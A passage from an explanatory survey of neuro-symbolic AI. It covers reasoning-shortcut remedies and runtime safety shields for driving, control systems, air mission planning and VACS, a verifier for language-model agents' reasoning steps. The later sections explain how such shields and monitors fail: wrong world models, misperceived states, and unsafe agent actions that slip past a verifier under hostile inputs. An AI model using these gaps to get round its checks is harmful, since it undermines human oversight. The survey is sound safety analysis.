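Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared these remedies, alone and together, on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives the concept F1. "Labels" means concept labels for every 4 and every 9 in the training data.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
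|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The labels for 4 and 9 should have been enough by themselves, because the 36 assignments differ only in one free number for the even digits and one for the odd digits, and these labels fix both. If all pairs are equally common, that means labelling about 3,360 of the 13,440 training images. Yet with these labels, DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.01 and its label accuracy was only 0.75, compared with 0.87 without them. The network had got stuck at a poor solution rather than finding another perfect one, and the entropy term helped it escape.

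Andolfi and Giunchiglia conclude that matching their method takes all three remedies, but the table shows that entropy and labels are enough for two of the systems. The semantic loss version still got 99% of the sums right with a concept F1 of 0.35. Marconato and colleagues, who found the same pattern in 2023, suggest that this happens because the semantic loss version predicts the sum with a separate neural layer, which gives it extra flexibility.

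### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method needs far fewer labels, in most tests one image per concept. It works as follows:

1. The network turns each labelled image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The average embedding of a concept's labelled images is that concept's centre, or prototype.
2. For a new image, the method measures the squared distance d(c) from its embedding to each centre and converts the distances into probabilities, p(c) = exp(−d(c)) / Σ exp(−d(c′)). If there are three centres at squared distances 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%.
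3. Where a concept has labelled images to spare, the network learns to classify them by these distances.
4. For the unlabelled images, the probabilities go into the usual rule-based loss. The method recalculates the centres as the network changes.

The rules and the similarity to labelled images therefore shape the same embedding. For an embedding z, the gradient of the rule-based loss L is

∇L = 2 Σ (∂L/∂p(c)) · p(c) · (m(c) − m̄),

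where m(c) is the centre of concept c and m̄ is the average of the centres, weighted by their probabilities. The factor p(c) gives nearby centres more influence. If reading an image as 4 or as 9 would satisfy the rules equally well, an image that already lies near the labelled 4 mostly moves towards 4. An ordinary softmax classifier has a gradient of the same form, with learned weights in place of the centres. The advantage probably comes from tying the centres to labelled images.

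In theory, one labelled image per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image. The proof assumes separability, meaning that all images of a concept lie closest to the same centre and different concepts have different centres. This assumption is strong because it already excludes every shortcut that merges digits, including 34 of the 35 in MNIST-EvenOdd. It also concerns the embedding that training is supposed to produce, so nobody can check it before training. If some handwritten 4s end up closer to the centre for 9, the labelled 4 doesn't correct them.

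The method worked well on MNIST-EvenOdd. For comparison, other networks received the same labelled images, along with more than 150 altered copies, either before the main training (pretraining) or again before every round of it. The table shows concept accuracy.

| System | No remedy | Pretraining | Repeated pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCN+ | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
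| Semantic loss | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

For the semantic loss, repeated pretraining works almost as well as prototypes, so part of the benefit of prototypes comes from showing the network the labelled images throughout training. Only prototypes worked for all four systems.

The method depends on having a labelled example of every concept. If a concept has none, the method places that concept's centre at random near the average of the known centres. On Kand-Logic, a task about the shapes and colours in abstract pictures, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one concept unlabelled and to 0.42 with two.

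When Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) reran the semantic loss version on MNIST-EvenOdd in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, the results were less consistent, with an average concept accuracy of 85% and a standard deviation of 17 points over ten runs. They attribute the spread to runs that learned shortcuts.

The paper's own method, Soft-PNet, keeps the prototypes but replaces the rule-based loss. Before training, a program lists concept assignments that satisfy the rules. For two images whose digits sum to 10, for example, the candidates are the nine pairs from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The method weights each candidate by its probability under the prototypes and trains the network towards the weighted average. Concept accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd was 96%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searches the valid assignments without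 prototypes.

On 4 × 4 Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, Soft-PNet classified 98.6% of the digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 90.0% without the prototypes and to 73.0% when the method kept only one candidate per board. Keeping a single candidate did more harm than removing the prototypes on all four measures, although Galván-López and colleagues call removing the prototypes the most damaging change. The prototypes therefore depend on a varied set of candidates.

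### Real driving images

None of these remedies has worked nearly as well on BDD-OIA. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts on 126 images and trained DeepProbLog with prototypes. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network used many more of its concepts. But F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and accuracy on the driving actions fell from 0.77 to 0.63. Without prototypes, the same labels gave an F1 of at most 0.11. These F1 scores are too low for a developer to rely on any of the networks to detect a pedestrian.

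Labeling the concepts in the whole training set helps more but also has limits. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, it raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39% to 61%, while action F1 fell from 71% to 68%. Adding an entropy term, with no concept labels, raised concept F1 to 48%. The two studies report very different scores for DeepProbLog without a remedy, so their figures are comparable only within each study. In a later overview, Marconato and colleagues describe finding effective remedies that need little annotation as an open problem.

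### Reporting the ambiguity

If developers can't remove the ambiguity, they can try to make the network's probabilities reflect it. On MNIST-Half, such a network would assign all its probability to one reading each for 0 and 1, and divide it equally among the three possible readings of each other digit. A developer would then know to label a 2, a 3 or a 4, and any one of these labels would settle the readings of all three.

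Training on labels alone doesn't usually produce such a network. Suppose the label is "stop" and the network can't distinguish whether the reason is a pedestrian or a red light. If it treats the two concepts as independent and gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability that neither is present is 0.25, so the probability of "stop" is only 0.75. To raise that to 1, the network has to give at least one concept a probability of 1, even without evidence favoring that concept.

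Averaging several networks avoids this problem. If one is certain of a pedestrian and another of a red light, both conclude "stop", and their average gives each concept a probability of 0.5. BEARS, the method in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), trains a group of networks to get the labels right while disagreeing about the concepts as much as possible. The paper measures calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and finds that shortcuts make ordinary systems overconfident about their concepts. On MNIST-Half, BEARS was more uncertain about the affected digits than plain DeepProbLog or DeepProbLog with other calibration methods.

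BEARS doesn't correct any concepts, and training several networks takes more compute than training one. Its warnings also depend on the networks learning different shortcuts. If they all classify pedestrians as red lights, their averaged prediction is as wrong and as confident as a single network's.

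## Where are shields used in safety-relevant settings, and what does the guarantee rest on there?

The concepts in ROAD-R, the driving dataset behind many of the earlier examples, are annotated, so reasoning shortcuts are not the main problem there. A detector can still leave a car unsafe because it makes ordinary recognition errors or because its rules are incomplete.

### Driving perception

The 41 labels cover 10 kinds of agent, 19 actions and 12 locations. Traffic lights count as agents and their colours as actions. A detector for these videos draws boxes around the agents in each frame, decides which labels apply to each box, and links boxes from successive frames into events. Each of the 243 rules applies only to the labels of a single box.

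Of these rules, 214 prohibit two labels from occurring together. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives two examples: a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left. Another 27 require a label to be accompanied by at least one of several others. For instance, anything that is crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The last two require every box to contain an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location.

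None of the rules governs the car's own actions. Labels such as "brake" and "stop" describe other road users, and the output doesn't include what the car itself does, so a rule like "stop at a red light" can't be written in this rule file. Each rule also applies to a single frame, so a detector can report a red light, then green, then red again within a fraction of a second and still comply.

Giunchiglia and colleagues found that the six video models broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions at a threshold of 0.1, and in about 99% at a threshold of 0.9. All six sometimes reported a light as both red and green. But many of the violations may come from predictions with few or no labels. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require an agent and a location, and a high threshold removes most labels. Most predictions broke about two rules, which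 is consistent with this explanation.

Stoian and colleagues report that frame-wise mean average precision rose from 0.288 to 0.303, a relative gain of about 5%, when they trained with a shield layer. A perfect detector would score 1, and a detection counts as correct only if its label is right and its box overlaps the annotated box closely enough. The detector was therefore still far from reliable, even though the shield removed every violation.

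Giunchiglia and colleagues' experiments help to separate the effects of training and repair. Repair at inference, weighted by how reliable the model was on each label, raised the score by at most 0.18 points out of 100 at the looser of two overlap requirements. Training with a penalty based on Łukasiewicz logic, a form of fuzzy logic, and then repairing the output raised it by more than a point for four of the six models. Nearly all of that gain came from the penalty, since adding the repair contributed at most 0.29 points. The penalty alone, however, never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. So the accuracy came mostly from training and the compliance came from repair. (These are the best scores over several settings, so they are probably a little flattering.)

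All of these tests used recorded video, where a wrong prediction has no effect on what happens next. On the road, a compliant prediction helps only if the detector has found the object and labelled it correctly, and the software that plans the car's movements responds properly.

### How an action shield works

An action shield checks what the system is about to do. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a model of the surroundings, a simple fallback controller, and an invariant. The invariant is a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. At each time step, the shield does the following:

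1. It takes the current state and the action that the network proposes.
2. It uses the model to predict the next state.
3. If that state is inside the invariant, it lets the network's action through.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback's action instead.

The system starts inside the invariant, and each step keeps it there because the shield either checks that the next state is inside it or uses the fallback. By induction, the system never reaches an unsafe state, whatever action the network outputs.

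Suppose a car is approaching a cliff and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop. The fallback is full braking, and the invariant contains every state in which the edge is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the edge, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it is inside the invariant. The network's action would hold this speed for another second, leaving the car 30 metres from the edge and still needing 40, so the shield brakes instead. After one second of braking, the car is moving at 15 metres per second, is 32.5 metres from the edge, and needs 22.5 metres to stop.

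Most systems have no such simple formula, so Zhu and colleagues search for an invariant automatically. In one example, a motor must keep a pendulum upright. They first fit a simple controller to the network's behaviour, such as the command −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the pendulum's angle and ω its angular velocity. A solver then looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the simple controller is running. The states where E is at most zero form the invariant. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the program tries again with a smaller region of starting states, and adds controllers until their invariants together cover all the starting states. A stricter version of the pendulum task needed three controllers.

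Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated control systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The network alone never failed on seven of them. The table shows the other eight.

| System | Failures without the shield | Interventions by the shield | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart with a pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
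| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.7% |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

The shield prevented every failure. Even for the oscillator, it overrode less than 2% of the network's five million decisions. The fallback alone would also have been safe, but it took an average of 1,913 steps to steady the cart and pole, compared with 681 for the network with its shield.

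The simulations and the proofs use the same equations of motion, so zero failures is the expected result, as the theorem implies, and doesn't show that the equations describe a real car. The model also approximates motion in steps of a hundredth of a second, assuming that speeds and forces stay constant within each step. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems. The method can allow for disturbances such as bends in the road, as long as they stay within known limits.

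A shield can fail when its model is wrong, even though the proof is still valid for that model. In the cliff example, suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car by only 3 metres per second squared. The car then needs about 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but the shield's model still gives 40. The shield begins to brake 50 metres from the edge, as before, and the car goes over at 10 metres per second.

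If engineers know that the environment has changed, they can build a new shield without retraining the network. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole on the cart by 15 centimetres, the old network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. Their program needed someone to enter the new length, and then built a new shield in about four minutes that prevented these failures with eight interventions.

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, leave out the prediction step. Their shield, Aegis, compares the network's command with that of a verified linear controller and uses the controller's command if the two differ by more than a set limit. In their quadcopter example, the limit is 0.59, so if the controller's command is −0.5, the shield allows a network command of −0.1 but replaces one of 0.3. On eight benchmark systems,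 Aegis corrected every unsafe command, with less than half the extra running time of Zhu and colleagues' shields and about a third fewer interventions. A proof that the linear controller is safe doesn't by itself cover commands up to 0.59 away from the controller's, so the limit needs its own justification. Aegis sets the limit with an optimization procedure designed to keep unnecessary interventions low.

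### When no safe action exists

Zhu and colleagues' shield always has a fallback. Many other shields only remove unsafe actions and let the network choose among the rest, which works only if at least one action remains. A requirement is realizable if the system can always find a safe action from the starting state onward, however the environment behaves.

Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold, such as "the car never reaches the edge". Alshiekh and colleagues, whose 2017 paper brought shields to reinforcement learning, turn the requirement into a game between the agent and its surroundings. A program marks every failure state as lost, then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this second step until no more states are added. For example, a car 30 metres from the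 cliff at 20 metres per second is in a lost state even though it has not yet reached the edge. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a lost state. If the starting state is lost, the requirement is unrealizable, meaning that no shield can enforce it.

With random events such as gusts of wind, every action may carry some risk. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, calculate for each state and action the lowest probability of failure within the next few steps, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most a limit λ. They prove that over N steps, the probability of failure is then at most

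1 − (1 − λ)^N,

provided the agent starts in a safe state, always knows its true state and never runs out of permitted actions.

The bound weakens quickly. With λ = 0.1, it reaches 96% after 30 steps, which guarantees almost nothing. Getting it down to 5% over the same 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.0017, but a lower λ leaves more of what Scarbro and colleagues call stuck states, in which the shield permits no action. Looking further ahead when building the shield doesn't improve the bound.

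Earlier shields of this kind avoided stuck states by comparing each action with the safest one available, so at least one action always passed. But the safest action can still be very dangerous. In the lost state above, full braking is the safest action, and the car still goes over the cliff. If a shield permits no action, the system needs a response from outside the shield, such as handing control to a person or stopping, which an aircraft can usually do on a taxiway but cannot do in the air.

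### When the shield does not know the true state

The shields described so far are given the current state. In practice, a network often has to estimate it from a camera image. If the network estimates that the car is 80 metres from the cliff when it is 30 metres away, the shield will check the proposed action for the wrong position.

In Scarbro and colleagues' method, the network returns a set of possible states instead of one. Conformal prediction uses test images with known positions to calculate how large these sets must be to contain the true state at least, say, 95% of the time. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set.

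They tested this in a simulator, on the task of keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot with a camera stood in for the aircraft, and the network sorted images into 15 combinations of position and heading. Compared with a shield that relied on the network's single best estimate, the new shield generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. With 95% sets, it also completed more runs. With 99% and 99.5% sets, it completed fewer because it often got stuck, and part of the drop in failures came from runs that stopped early.

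The 95% guarantee applies to images from the same distribution as the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues collected the calibration images by placing the robot at random, but a shielded robot visits some positions much more often than others. They therefore leave a proof of safety for the complete system to future work. The guarantee also applies to one image at a time. If errors were independent, the probability that all 30 sets in a 30-step run contained the true state would be only about 21%.

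*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a later method that does come with a proof. The method estimates how often the network gives each reading in each true state, with a confidence interval for each rate. The shield then uses the system's actions and readings so far to track a range for the probability that the system is in each state.

They work through a case with two states, which could be an aircraft to the left and to the right of the centre line. Before the next image, the probability of "left" is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network reports "left" with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when this is true and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is false. If it now reports "left", Bayes' rule gives a lowest probability of

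0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and a highest of 0.87. Suppose steering right is safe only if the aircraft is on the left. The shield uses the lowest value, so it would permit the turn if the required probability were 0.5 and block it if it were 0.6.

Scarbro and Mangal prove that if the true error rates lie inside the intervals, every action the shield permits has at least the required probability of being one that a shield with perfect perception would allow. Their statistical method makes the intervals correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%. But the intervals can be wide. If the network reads one position correctly in all 100 of its test images, the exact 95% interval still allows an error rate of up to 3.6%. With 15 states and 15 possible readings, there are 225 intervals, and all of them must be correct at once. Dividing the 5% risk equally among them raises the limit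 to 8.7%, though more labelled images would lower it.

The method assumes that the model of how the system moves is exact, so it would not have helped with the wet road. The guarantee also no longer applies if conditions missing from the labelled images, such as fog, push an error rate outside its interval. On four simulated problems, the method and its variants improved safety over the best earlier shields. The version with the proof was too slow for the largest of these problems. A faster version, which samples possible states, could handle larger problems but doesn't have the same guarantee.

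Probabilistic logic shields also use probabilities from sensors, but they adjust the network's choice instead of blocking actions. For each action, the rules and the sensor readings give a probability that the action is safe. The shield multiplies the network's probability for the action, π(a), by this number and rescales:

π′(a) = π(a) · P(safe | a) / Σ π(a′) · P(safe | a′).

The sum runs over all available actions. This is the conditioning formula of the probabilistic layers, with "safe" as the constraint. Suppose a driving network chooses "go" with probability 0.8 and "stop" with probability 0.2. Stopping is always safe, and going is safe if there is no pedestrian.

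| Detector's probability of a pedestrian | Probability of "go" after the shield |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 |

If a pedestrian is in the road and the detector reports a probability of 0.01, the car behaves almost as if it had no shield. A detector that has learned to confuse pedestrians with red lights would cause the same problem. Even when the detector is right, a car that samples its actions from the resulting probabilities will sometimes drive on unless the detector is completely certain.

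### Planning air missions

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag et al., 2026) adds a HardNet layer to a network that plans air strikes in a commercial wargame simulator. Each of the 8,640 possible plans sets the routes, the weapons, the use of decoys, the timing of an attack on the air defences, and the condition for continuing to the target. A mission counts as a violation if a crewed aircraft is lost, lands with less than 15% of its fuel, or enters closed airspace.

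In this system, the layer takes a list of uncertified plans and caps the score of each at a large negative number, which guarantees that the network chooses them with probability zero. Each rule concerns a single score, so HardNet's correction formula reduces to masking. The layer has no part in deciding which plans are certified.

A separate program makes that decision. It can compute before the mission which strike routes cross closed airspace, and it excludes them. For the other risks, five classifiers trained on simulated missions predict the probability of a violation, and the program certifies a plan if the highest prediction is at most 5%. After training, the program checks these predictions against a further set of missions and tightens the limit where necessary. In one scenario, 21 of 400 such missions ended in a violation, so the program lowered the limit there from 5% to 1.3%.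 Bagci and colleagues state that "certified" refers to a learned screen, not a formal guarantee. Standing down is always certified, so the network always has a permitted plan.

They trained each planner three times and tested it in five scenarios, running a total of 3,000 simulated missions with its recommended plan and another 3,000 with plans sampled from its probabilities. The table compares the HardNet planner with an unconstrained planner, one penalized when its average violation rate exceeds 5%, and a rule that always stands down. The score combines damage to targets, aircraft survival and several smaller factors.

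| Planner | Violations, recommended plan | Violations, sampled plans | Missions that did not press on to the target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 44.2% | 42.9% | 0% | 0.686 |
| Penalty on the average | 0.4% | 5.8% | 26.7% | 0.581 |
| HardNet and certified plans | 0.5% | 0.6% | 26.3% | 0.574 |
| Always stand down | 0% | – | 100% | 0.340 |

(HardNet's last two violation percentages correspond to 16 and 19 missions. The share that did not press on and the score are for recommended plans.) If a planner always picks its most probable plan, the penalty works as well as the shield. The shield does better when plans are sampled, because it restricts every plan that the network can produce. HardNet's violation rate was at most 3% in every scenario and every training run. Some planners trained on the average rate did much worse in one scenario than overall. One of them had violations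 in 3.4% of all its missions but in 17% of those in that scenario.

The HardNet planner's clean record depends partly on standing down. In two of the scenarios, the unconstrained planner found plans that hit their targets with no violations in 200 tests, so safe and effective plans existed. The HardNet planner found such a plan in one of its six runs in these scenarios. It stood down in four runs, and in the remaining run it flew every mission without a violation but destroyed nothing.

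The cause is a shortage of evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan has a violation rate of at most 5% takes at least 59 trials without a violation, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. During training, the planner could try uncertified plans only while its violation rate stayed near 5%. In one run, it sent aircraft on to the target in 58 exploratory missions of one scenario, and 55 ended in a violation, so it learned little about the safe plans. An uncertified plan may therefore be dangerous, or it may just have had too few trials.

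### Teams of software agents

Some shields check the reasoning steps of language models. In VACS (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026), four AI agents work on the same question and combine their answers. A program breaks each agent's text into steps, each with an operation, its arguments and a claim. A verifier then checks every step against formal rules. For example, a step must not contradict an established fact or break a restriction stated in the task.

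If a step passes, the agent carries it out. If it fails, the shield generates alternatives, discards those the verifier rejects, and chooses the remaining one that is best supported by the facts and closest in meaning to the original. If none remains, it abstains. Only approved steps can run, so the shield can't introduce a new violation of the rules it enforces. Zhang and colleagues add that this doesn't ensure that the alternatives include a correct action. Abstaining can also be harmful. In a cyberattack, for example, the intruder may still be active while the shield waits for an acceptable response.

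In tests on questions about mathematics, medicine and responses to cyberattacks, VACS never gave a logically inconsistent answer, whereas simple majority voting did so 31.7% of the time. Accuracy was 95.0% in mathematics, 85.4% in medicine and 90.0% in cybersecurity. So about one medical answer in seven was wrong even though the verifier found no inconsistency in it.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed the shields. Inconsistency on the mathematics questions rose from 0% to 14.7%, but accuracy stayed at 95.0%. The gain in accuracy over majority voting came from other parts of the system, which estimate each agent's priorities and weight its vote accordingly.

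The verifier also depends on the program that turns text into formal steps. If an agent wrongly records that a patient has no penicillin allergy, the verifier can approve a penicillin prescription because it contradicts nothing in the record. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, not evidence that the system is ready for use.

VACS doesn't apply every rule to every agent. It estimates how much weight an agent gives to each of five values, one of which is safety, and enforces the rule for a value only if its weight is above a threshold. An agent that cares little about safety therefore has no safety rule in its own shield, although such an agent would seem to need one most. The weights add up to 1, so at a threshold of 0.4, which gave the best accuracy in one test, at most two of the five rules can apply to any agent. An agent that values all five equally would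 have none. (The paper describes a higher threshold as stricter, but by its own formula a higher threshold enforces fewer rules.)

In stress tests with hostile inputs, VACS rejected or replaced unsafe actions in 96.8% of cases. Its shield never runs an action that fails the verifier, so the unsafe actions in the other 3.2% presumably broke none of the rules the shield was enforcing.
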